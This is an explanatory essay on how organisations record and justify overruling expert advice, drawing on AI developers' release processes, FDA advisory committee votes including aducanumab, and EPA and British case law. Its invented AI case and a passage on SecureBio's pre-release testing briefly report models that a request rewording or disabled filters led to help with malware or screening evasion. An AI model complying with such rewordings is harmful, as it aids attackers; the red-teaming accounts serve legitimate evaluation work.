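# How organisations should record and answer expert advice they choose to overrule

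## What it means to overrule expert advice, and what a record of it contains

Organisations that take risky decisions often ask experts for a recommendation first. To overrule expert advice is to receive a recommendation and then decide against all or part of it. Sometimes drug regulators overrule their panels of outside specialists, ministers overrule scientific councils, company boards overrule consultants, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) overrule the outside groups that test their models. Some organisations must then reply to the expert in writing by a fixed date and publish the reply, while others leave no record of the advice.

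In an invented case, an AI developer plans to release a new model on 1 June. In May it gives early access to an external evaluator, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The evaluator finds that a simple rewording of a request gets the model to help write working malware in 6 of 50 attempts. It recommends delaying the release by four weeks so that the company can fix the weakness and the evaluator can test again. The chief executive reads the report, talks to the engineers, and releases the model on 1 June.

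The evaluator is the adviser, who gives an expert recommendation on request that does not bind the decision-maker. The chief executive is the decision-maker, who has the authority to act and so can follow or reject the advice. The recommendation is the four-week delay. The 6 in 50 figure is a finding, which the chief executive can accept while rejecting the delay.

### Why advice seldom binds

The chief executive, not the evaluator, is accountable if the release goes badly. The chief executive also has to consider things that nobody asked the evaluator about, such as whether the older model still on sale has worse weaknesses than the new one, or whether a second evaluator saw no problem. An adviser whose advice was binding would in effect be the decision-maker, and would need the wider information and accountability that go with that job.

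Britain debated this publicly after the Home Secretary removed a scientist, David Nutt, from the government's advisory council on drug misuse in 2009. In *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government 2009*, the Campaign for Science and Engineering (2009), a lobby group for scientists, called for clear rules on how and why a minister could dismiss an adviser. The group still accepted that ministers have the right to make the policy decision. In return, it asked that ministers publish their reasons for rejecting a committee's recommendation, and that committee members stay free to discuss the evidence behind it.

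The UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), published the following March, set out similar obligations for both sides. Under these principles, advisers respect the government's "democratic mandate" and recognise that science is only part of the evidence. Ministers do not criticise or reject advice before it is published. They explain publicly any decision that departs from it, and they normally meet the committee's chair before making that decision final.

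The bargain only partly applies to companies. A chief executive has no democratic mandate, and the company earns money from the release while people outside it bear much of the risk. The company may still be right to overrule its evaluator, who has not seen everything, but outsiders have less reason to take its word that it is right.

### Rejection, partial adoption, deferral and silence

The simplest case is full rejection, where the company releases the model unchanged on 1 June. This is also the easiest case to record, because anyone who has the advice can see that the company did not follow it.

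Partial adoption is harder to describe honestly. Suppose the chief executive keeps the date but releases the model only to 200 vetted customers. The evaluator asked for a fix and a second test and got neither, but the company will want to say it acted on the advice, which is true in a way. The remedy is to answer the advice item by item, with a reason for each item left out. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI doing this with reviewers' suggestions on its gpt-oss models.

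Deferral means putting off the answer, usually to get more tests or a second opinion. It amounts to overruling the advice if the company releases the model in the meantime, because the effect is the same as rejection, only without reasons. If the company holds the release too, the evaluator gets the delay it wanted. A deferral therefore needs an end date and a note of what the company will do until then.

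Silence is the worst of these for anyone reviewing the decision later. If the model was released and nobody replied to the finding, the reviewer can't tell whether the chief executive weighed the finding and discounted it, misread it, or never saw it. The first might be good judgment. A deadline for the decision-maker to respond at least makes a missing answer visible.

### Disagreeing about facts, and disagreeing about how much risk to accept

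"Delay the release" sounds like one judgment, but it rests on an estimate of the danger and on a view about how much danger is tolerable. A crude sum separates the two. Waiting four weeks is worthwhile when

$$p \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious harm that the delay would prevent, $H$ is the size of that harm, and $C$ is the cost of waiting. Put the harm at $1 billion and the cost of waiting at $10 million. Delay then makes sense once $p$ is above 1%.

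Suppose the evaluator puts $p$ at 3% and the company puts it at 0.2%. They disagree about facts, so more testing could settle the question or at least narrow the gap. The company may have a good reason for its lower estimate. For example, the evaluator may have tested the model without the filter that sits in front of the public product. The company should answer with evidence, such as the filter's results on the same 50 attempts, and send it before the release, with time for the evaluator to reply. The chief executive's confidence doesn't count as evidence, because the company went to the evaluator for its greater knowledge of the subject.

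Now suppose both sides accept 3%, but waiting would cost $50 million because of contracts the evaluator has never seen. The break-even point moves to 5%, and the company releases. No further test bears on this disagreement, and the evaluator has no special standing in it. What the company owes here is an admission: it accepts the finding, it has chosen to run a 3% risk, a named person made that choice, and these are the benefits that person thought worth it. The audience differs too. Evidence should go to the adviser, who can check it. An acceptance of risk should go to the people who oversee the company or who would suffer the harm. (The sum also shows why nobody should leave it to the company alone. The $50 million is the company's own loss, while most of the $1 billion would fall on other people.)

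The distinction still holds in real disputes, where the figures are less tidy and nobody has a good estimate of $p$ for a new kind of harm. In 2010 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted the government to reject an expert committee's assessment of the evidence only in "exceptional circumstances", with written reasons to its chair, according to a news item of the time, *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*. Under that strict rule about evidence, a minister could still accept the evidence and choose another policy. The government's published principles contain no such test, but they do require ministers to represent the evidence accurately when they explain their decisions.

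The hard cases are those where the evidence is thin. If nobody can show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, the argument looks factual but is mostly about who has to prove what, which is a question of risk tolerance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, reports that OpenAI has treated its own models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Another company could look at the same test results, require proof of danger instead, and release with fewer safeguards, without either company having misread the data.

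A company that has decided to run a risk has a motive to present the decision as a dispute about facts, because "we do not believe the model is dangerous" sounds better than "we believe the danger is worth it". Advisers also confuse the two when they report "unsafe to release" without saying what level of risk they would have called safe. On a good form for written reasons, the decision-maker would have to state how far they disagree with the advisers about the size of the risk, and how far about the level of risk that is acceptable.

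### The parts of a full record

Applied to the invented case, a full record might look like this.

| Part | What the file holds | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The advice as given | The evaluator's report of 20 May, unedited, with the 6-in-50 result and the request for four weeks | Nobody can soften the advice afterwards |
| The decision and written reasons | A signed page from the chief executive, dated before the release, that answers the finding and the request separately | A better decision; accountability |
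| Dissent | A note by the head of security, who wanted to wait, in that person's own words | Learning; fairness to the dissenter |
| What the company publishes | The advice and the reasons, with a statement of what the company removed | Accountability to outsiders |
| What someone checks later | A forecast of fewer than ten confirmed malware cases by 1 September, and the name of the person who will count them | Learning |

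Keeping the advice "as given" can be difficult because advice changes while people are still discussing it. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, got early access to an OpenAI model on 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it shared preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November. An early variant, with its outer filters switched off, had rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. (Variants with the full public safeguards refused throughout.) The advice worked as it should, but a file with only the last version of such a report could hide what the adviser first found, and a file with only the first would make the company look worse than it was.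 SecureBio's public summary includes both the early finding and the later result.

Organisations can most easily skip the later check, because by then attention has moved on from the decision. The check works only if the written reasons include something that could turn out to be wrong. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". In the invented case, such a condition might be a public post explaining the rewording trick. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to revisit certain decisions to use models internally and to discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given new information.

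A record also serves as legal protection. Directors are in a better position in court if they can show that they read the advice, asked questions and gave reasons. This purpose conflicts with the others. A lawyer wants reasons that show a careful process and concede little. Someone hoping to learn from the decision wants the record to say "we thought the chance was about 3% and went ahead", which a plaintiff would quote in court. Writing reasons down can improve a decision only before it is final, but a memo written the week after may still make the process look careful.

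Publishing the malware finding in full would reveal the technique to attackers, and advisers who expect the public to read their advice may write more cautiously. The obvious compromise is to keep a full internal record and publish a shorter one, but it then matters a great deal who shortens it. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public risk reports, where it argues how much risk its models pose and why that risk is acceptable. Under the terms OpenAI described in 2025, outside assessors submit their publications to the company for approval.

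### How developers decide on a frontier AI release

A release decision is a developer's decision to make a model available, to the public or for use inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Staff test the model and compile a report on its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders whom top management appoints for one-year terms, judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, and then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. The chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can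 reverse it. A system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, accompanies the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. These details may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

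Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months rather than for each model, though a significantly more capable public model needs its own analysis. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

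External evaluations have tended to come late. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before OpenAI released the model. The evaluator Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, such tests often covered only the finished model shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the most serious risks arise from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards, so advice could matter at more than one point. The same month, OpenAI began to let four outside organisations work inside the company under protocols that cover dispute resolution and publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

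Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, independent experts' opinions go into the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group reads, so an outside expert may be advising another adviser. Suppose an evaluator calls for delay, but the group disagrees and recommends release. A chief executive who then releases on schedule has followed the group's advice, and a record of only the chief executive's decision would show agreement even though the evaluator was overruled. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, so the disagreement could appear there. It also commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose there that management went against the group, or that the group went against an outside expert.

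## Drug regulators that went against their advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, gets some of its advice at public meetings that usually end in a vote. Researchers can therefore compare the advisers' recommendations with the agency's actions across hundreds of decisions. This comparison is harder to make for AI companies, which mostly get outside advice in private.

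### How a committee meeting works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, or standing panels of outside experts, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The agency decides on most new drugs without consulting them. It calls a meeting mainly when a drug is an important new type of medicine or the decision looks especially hard, KFF Health News reported in *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

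The FDA panel that met on 6 November 2020 to discuss aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, had a fairly typical membership. FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020) lists eleven voting members. Seven belonged to the standing committee, of whom six were academics in fields such as neurology and statistics and one was a senior nurse who represented consumers. The other four joined for that meeting only, and one of them represented patients. An AbbVie employee represented the drug industry but had no vote, and neither did the FDA's own staff. Temporary members made up about half of the voters at drug meetings from 2017 to 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Members disclose their financial interests on a form, which the FDA checks for conflicts.

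Before an advisory committee meeting, the FDA announces the date, invites written comments and posts briefing papers online. Alzforum (2020) reported that the FDA promised the papers two days before the aducanumab meeting and forwarded comments received by 23 October to the committee members. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their analyses, members question them, and patients and other outsiders can usually speak.

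The members then discuss some of the FDA's written questions and vote on others. After voting, they explain their choices aloud, which matters because a yes or no can leave out much of a member's reasoning. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* collects cases in which members of the cancer-drug panel said they had struggled to choose. The FDA publishes minutes and a transcript, so anyone can look up the tally and the members' reasons.

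The agency decides after the committee votes, and the vote is not binding. When the agency approves a drug the committee favoured, it typically does so about ten weeks after the meeting.

### How often the FDA disagrees

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) examined all 376 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 that held votes, covering every kind of medical product. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In 75% of those disagreements the agency was more restrictive than its advisers, for instance by refusing a drug they had supported. Disagreement was more likely when the committee itself was divided, and when the question was about a safety measure rather than a new approval. Media coverage, members' conflicts of interest and statements by public speakers made no detectable difference.

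*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that could be compared with them. For new drugs, the agency followed 97% of the yes votes but only 67% of the no votes. This makes the agency look more permissive than its advisers, which seems to conflict with the earlier study.

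Most of the contradiction disappears once the date of the comparison is fixed. Daval and colleagues checked each vote on a new drug twice.

| Committee's vote | FDA agreed, one year after the vote | FDA agreed, by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals are smaller in the second column because it leaves out eight votes that were superseded by a later vote on the same drug. After one year the FDA had gone against 22 yes votes and 8 no votes, so 73% of its disagreements were restrictive, nearly the same share as Zhang and colleagues found, also with a one-year limit. By the end of 2022 it disagreed with only 5 yes votes and 20 no votes. Companies keep running trials and reapplying, so the longer a researcher waits, the more drugs reach the market, whatever the committee said.

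Neither column is an exact count of overrulings. The FDA eventually approved all but five of the 22 drugs in the first group, so most of those disagreements were delays. Many approvals after a no vote came years later, when there may have been new evidence that the committee had not seen. The FDA approved eight drugs within a year of a no vote (about one in eight no votes), and these are the clearest candidates for real overrulings. The agency could have removed the doubt about the later approvals by asking its advisers to vote again, but it rarely did. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes in twelve years, and in six of them the committee switched from no to yes.

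The two studies still differ somewhat at one year, since one found 14% disagreement on new drugs and the other found 22% on all products. The second study's wider sample probably explains much of the difference, because it includes the safety questions on which Zhang and colleagues found more disagreement.

In 2025, the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees in three of seven decisions, or 43%, compared with 16% for 2020 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies that BioSpace reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven decisions are too few to show a trend. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements in seven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

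A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advisers influenced the agency either. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do, or the agency may set up the meeting to favour the answer it wants. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, drew a different lesson from the long-run figures. She suspects, as Craven (2023) reported in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, that the agency's real question to its committees is "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" On that reading, the agency treats a no vote as a list of problems to solve. That could be reasonable if the public wants fast access to new drugs, but troubling if it is the industry that wants it.

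### The aducanumab votes

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Fuller data later showed that patients on the high dose in Study 302 declined 22% less than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In Study 301, the high dose did slightly worse than placebo. Biogen also had encouraging results from Study 103, a small early trial that mainly tested safety.

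The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) lists the four voting questions it put to the committee. The tallies below come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
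| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given everything, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question was worded in the drug's favour. Members were asked to judge Study 302 "without regard for Study 301", an identically designed trial that had failed, and still only one of them said yes. Unusually, the FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document, and some members found it hard to tell the regulator's view from the company's, according to RAPS's *adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) called the joint document unprecedented and complained that such close work with Biogen had compromised the reviewers' independence.

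The four questions put to the committee did not cover whether the FDA should approve the drug or, more importantly, whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients. The third question came closest to the latter, but a drug can clear plaque without slowing the disease.

### An approval on different grounds

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab through accelerated approval, a route for drugs that treat serious diseases. The usual route requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. Accelerated approval instead allows evidence that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit itself. The effect must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and the company must run a further trial to confirm that benefit. For aducanumab the surrogate was amyloid on a brain scan, and the FDA gave Biogen up to nine years for the confirmatory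 trial.

Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, wrote to the committee's chair the same day. In the letter, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) reported the final vote accurately and explained the new route. Dunn also conceded that accelerated approval was "not directly discussed during the advisory committee meeting", because the meeting had focused on evidence of clinical benefit.

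That was a mild way to put it. The committee skipped the subject because a senior FDA official had indicated that the agency was not considering accelerated approval, according to *A review of public comments*, a study of the later dispute over whether Medicare, the public insurer, should pay for the drug. The agency had "expressly disavowed the pathway" at the meeting, in the words of Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question*. (Aduhelm was the drug's brand name.)

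By September 2021 three members of the committee had resigned. Some of them said the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. Many of the November panellists took up the missing question in a medical journal, after the drug was already on the market. One of them, the epidemiologist Caleb Alexander, told Healio that the article let them reflect on whether amyloid was a suitable surrogate (*Use of amyloid surrogate endpoint in Aduhelm approval sets dangerous precedent*, 2021).

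### The FDA's case, and where it falls short

The FDA had a better case for approving aducanumab than its critics sometimes allow. Its committee had advised it not to rely on Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug helps patients, and in a sense the agency took that advice, because it did not grant the standard approval that such evidence would have supported. The clinical reviewer, Kevin Krudys, and the clinical pharmacology team had both argued for standard approval (FDA, 2021). The pharmacologists concluded from simulations that a useless drug would almost never produce such a pattern of results, and they also saw a link between plaque removal and slower decline across several drugs of the same kind. Accelerated approval was the more cautious choice, and it required another trial for a disease with no good treatment.

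In the memorandum, Dunn also openly set out why the statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, advised against approval: one trial had succeeded, an identical one had failed, and no later exploratory analysis could cancel the failure. FDA leaders had overruled their scientists before, as with the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, but this time the scientists were split. Nearly two years later, the agency's drug officials still defended the decision. They expected the large trial of a newer amyloid drug, Leqembi, to support their view of the surrogate, according to Citeline's *Aduhelm Shows Need For More FDA Transparency On Approval Decisions, Surrogate Endpoints*.

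Even if the FDA was right about amyloid, its record of the decision would be incomplete. The approval depended on two claims, first that aducanumab removes plaque and second that removing plaque probably slows the disease. Hardly anyone disputed the first, but Massie had argued against the second that patients who lost more plaque did not reliably decline more slowly. A panel of neurologists and statisticians was well suited to judge that question, but the FDA never asked it to. Dunn's letter therefore gave a reason for the decision without answering the advice. The committee had said that the trials did not show a benefit, and Dunn replied that the approval no longer required them to show one.

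This failure is easy to miss because every document in the file can be accurate, as the votes, the letter and the memorandum were on the main facts. A reviewer can catch it by checking whether the record shows that the advisers had a chance to comment on the claim the decision depends on most. If it doesn't, the decision-maker has new grounds on which it has taken no outside advice, and should either go back to the advisers or say plainly that it chose not to.

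Going back to the committee would have been practical, since seven months passed between the meeting and the approval. FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) shows that the November session was a six-hour video call, so a second one on a single question would have been little burden. Delay can harm patients who are getting worse, but a few weeks is short compared with the nine years the FDA allowed for the confirmatory trial.

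In a survey of more than 400 FDA committee members by the firm 3D Communications, 94% said the agency should develop a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. Such a process would help, but it would have to require the explanation to address the committee's advice. Dunn's letter would probably have satisfied a requirement only to explain the decision.

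### What investigators found in the files

Two committees of Congress investigated the approval and published some of the FDA's internal papers as *Aduhelm Investigation* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022). The oldest is a record of a meeting on 2 July 2019, at which FDA and Biogen staff set up a "collaborative workstream" to interpret the two halted trials. A joint leadership team was to talk twice a week. Krudys and Massie, who later wrote opposing reviews, both attended the meeting. The agenda also called for the group to agree on "Biogen support for record of meetings", so Biogen would help document the FDA's dealings with the company. The FDA later examined those dealings in an internal review dated 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval.

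The regulator had helped to build the analysis that it then asked the committee to judge, so it was more important than usual for the briefing papers to separate views clearly. Working closely with a company is not improper in itself, and someone had to interpret the interrupted trials.

The files also include minutes of an internal FDA council that discussed the drug on 31 March and 7 April 2021. The minutes record the disagreement among the staff well. They list the statisticians' objections one by one, including the claim that the simulations had badly underestimated the odds of a false positive, and give the pharmacologists' replies, such as the argument that a weak link in individual patients can coexist with a strong one across groups. There is no such record of the outside experts' views on the surrogate, because nobody had asked for them.

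### Fewer meetings, and a plan to end votes on single drugs

The FDA was already consulting its advisory committees less often well before 2025. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

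The drop in 2025 was sharper. The agency held 14 meetings across all its committees that year, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). The health department had fired most of the staff who organised the meetings. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs.

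Tidmarsh's reasons, as KFF Health News reported them, had some merit. The meetings take a great deal of work, and the experts' time might be better spent on questions that affect many products, such as how to measure improvement in muscular dystrophy. Tidmarsh also thought the meetings were mainly useful for letting the public see how the FDA worked, and the agency had begun to publish its letters telling companies why it had turned down their drugs. Another official, speaking anonymously to reporters in March 2026, was blunter, calling the committees costly and slow and saying the experts "do not do their homework". Even Robert Califf, a former commissioner who defends the system, once suggested that the panels might do better to deliberate without voting.

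Califf's main objection to the plan was that FDA staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, similarly pointed out that a committee meeting invites advice while the decision is still open, whereas a rejection letter explains a decision the agency has already made. The letters also don't cover approvals against advice, like that of aducanumab, because the FDA sends them only when it refuses a drug.

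Some companies also objected. Sydnexis, which makes an eye treatment, told Lawrence that the FDA had asked it to prepare for a committee meeting, then cancelled the meeting after the company had spent millions doing so. The agency rejected the treatment two months later. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner throughout this period, had complained in 2022 that skipping a committee meeting before approving Covid boosters for children was "a slap in the face to science".

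Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025, and Makary left in May 2026 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). By July, panels were again voting on single products. One panel voted down a muscular dystrophy therapy from Capricor (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA had cancelled an earlier meeting on the therapy and then rejected it in 2025. It rejected the therapy again in November 2026, this time alleging "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

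The other case went in the company's favour. The FDA had twice refused a melanoma drug from Replimune before an advisory panel voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were meaningful, as Carey reported in *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*. The FDA approved the drug on 6 August, although its own scientists had argued against it at the panel meeting, according to Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*. The panel's vote may have persuaded the agency, but the agency also had a new leader by then.

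In September 2026 the FDA (2026) called its committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. Its policy may not be settled, because it got another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, on 1 December (Gardner, 2026). Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members, a job that career staff used to handle.

A record of expert advice needs to include who chose the advisers and what interests they had, as an FDA committee meeting on peptides in July 2026 shows. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some clinics sell them as injections for energy or healing. The FDA's staff advised against letting specialist pharmacies dispense one called BPC-157, for which they had found a single small human study of effectiveness. The committee backed it by eight votes to six, with one abstention. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor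 of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that the yes votes came largely from members who represent or advise telehealth companies, which stand to profit. Some of those members argued that patients would otherwise buy the drug on the grey market, which is a serious argument whoever makes it. But the vote count alone would make this panel look as authoritative as the one that judged aducanumab. The FDA has yet to make a final rule on BPC-157, and either decision will go against its committee or its staff.

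## What written reasons must contain

The FDA's letter on aducanumab would have satisfied a duty simply to "give reasons", even though it did not answer the committee's advice. A few laws also require the decision-maker to explain why the decision differs from the advice. Judges have had to work out what such an explanation must contain.

### Two laws that demand an explanation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollutants such as ozone and soot. A panel of independent scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews the limits every five years and recommends changes. The EPA may reject them, but section 307(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act requires it to summarise the panel's findings and recommendations when it proposes a limit. If the proposal "differs in any important respect" from the recommendations, the EPA must add "an explanation of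 the reasons for such differences". Section 307(d)(6) applies the same duty to the final rule. A federal appeals court restated both provisions as current law in June 2026, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (available on FindLaw).

The EPA therefore explains itself twice. The earlier explanation may be more useful, because critics can challenge the reasoning during public comment on the proposal, while the agency can still change its decision.

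Article 10 of EU Regulation 726/2004 creates a similar duty for medicines. The European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion on a new drug, and the European Commission takes the binding decision. If the Commission's draft decision departs from the opinion, the Commission must explain the differences in detail. It sends the draft to the member states and the applicant. If the Commission thinks a member state has raised an important new scientific question that the agency did not address, it sends the application back to the agency. The FDA had no such rule when it approved aducanumab on new grounds.

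The Commission rarely departs from the agency's opinion, so American judges have had much more occasion to say what counts as an explanation.

### How American judges test the explanation

In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Its scientists had recommended 13 or 14. They cited three studies (from Phoenix, eight Canadian cities and Santa Clara County in California) that linked short spells of pollution to ill health in places where the annual average was below 15. The EPA replied that it did not dispute those findings, but thought it "more appropriate" to use short-term studies for its separate 24-hour limit.

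The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears these challenges, found the reply inadequate in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009). By calling its approach "more appropriate", the EPA had stated a conclusion without giving a reason. Illness in cities that already met the annual limit looked like evidence about that limit, and the EPA had to explain why it was not. The agency had also claimed that its approach was consistent with the panel's advice, although the panel had directly challenged that approach. Finally, it had predicted that cutting pollution on the worst days would cut it on ordinary days, because this had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but the fall in those cities had probably come from controls on other pollutants.

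The EPA lost because it had not engaged with its advisers' argument. The judges did not decide that 15 was the wrong number, and they give the agency what they call an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data. Legal Planet's commentary on the case, *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), remarks on the striking weight that the views of advisers and career staff carry in court, even after political leaders override them.

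The EPA did better with ozone. In 2008 it lowered the limit from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million, although all 23 members of its ozone panel wanted a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. It argued that the evidence of harm became less certain below 0.075, and that choosing a level was a policy judgment. The court accepted this in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). It said the EPA must give "a sound scientific reason" for rejecting the panel's science. If the EPA accepts the science, it may still choose a different limit on policy grounds, but it must explain that choice, and judges will mostly defer to it. This resembles the distinction between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about how much risk to accept.

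The D.C. Circuit also stopped agencies from turning any scientific dispute into a policy choice by calling the evidence uncertain. Whether the evidence is uncertain is itself a scientific question. If the panel had concluded that people were likely to suffer harm at 0.070, the court would have found the EPA's general remarks about declining certainty "unacceptable".

The panel cited "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit no higher than 0.070, but never made clear whether it expected harm at that level or wanted a safety margin. The judges therefore treated the number as a policy view and deferred to the EPA's. That seems a little harsh on the scientists, though their evidence at low levels was thin. The key experiments each had 30 volunteers, at most six of whom lost a worrying amount of lung function below 0.08, and one panel member called the number of data points "pitiful". Advisers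 who want a proper answer should mark which of their statements are findings.

In the same case the EPA lost on a second ozone limit, meant to protect plants. The panel wanted a limit on exposure over a whole season, set no higher than 15 units (parts per million multiplied by hours). The EPA argued that its ordinary limit would protect plants about as well, but it compared that limit only with a seasonal limit of 21, which was weaker than the panel had recommended. The ordinary limit protected plants less well than the stricter limits the panel favoured.

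The 2026 Kentucky case provides a good model for written reasons, although the EPA was departing from its own earlier decision. In 2020 one administrator kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12, and in 2024 the next cut it to 9. The second administrator cited new studies and identified the step at which their reasoning differed. The first had given weight to the average of the pollution levels reported in the main studies, which was 13.5. The second looked at the lowest of them, 9.3, and set the limit just below it, so anyone who thinks 9 is too strict can see which choice to dispute. The court upheld the rule on those reasons, even though the EPA, under new leadership again, was by then asking the judges to strike it down.

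### Britain's "cogent reasons"

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints of "maladministration", or bad treatment by government departments. In March 2006 the ombudsman reported on leaflets that had encouraged people to stay in company pension schemes. The leaflets, which the government issued between 1996 and 2004, failed to warn readers that they could lose their pensions if a scheme closed, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. The report came out on 15 March. The New Law Journal dates the minister's rejection of the finding to 16 March. (The speed proves little, because departments normally see these reports in draft.)

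In February 2008 the Court of Appeal held that a minister who rejects an ombudsman's finding needs cogent reasons, because Parliament gave the job of making findings to the ombudsman. The minister's side had argued that a reader of one leaflet would not have mistaken a legal minimum for pension funding for a guarantee that every scheme was safe. That might have been enough on an ordinary legal test, since a reasonable minister could perhaps have believed it, but the court held that the minister's rejection of the finding was irrational. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* explains that the court also rejected the ombudsman's claim that ministers must accept such findings unless a court quashes them.

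Judges admit that "cogent" is vague. In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury*, a 2009 case about a failed insurer, the High Court took cogent reasons to mean reasons "other than merely a preference for its own view". It added that the test applies directly only to the ombudsman's findings. A minister who refuses a recommended remedy, such as compensation, justifies the refusal to Parliament instead. English judges separated findings from policy in much the same way as the D.C. Circuit, though no statute spelled out a duty to explain.

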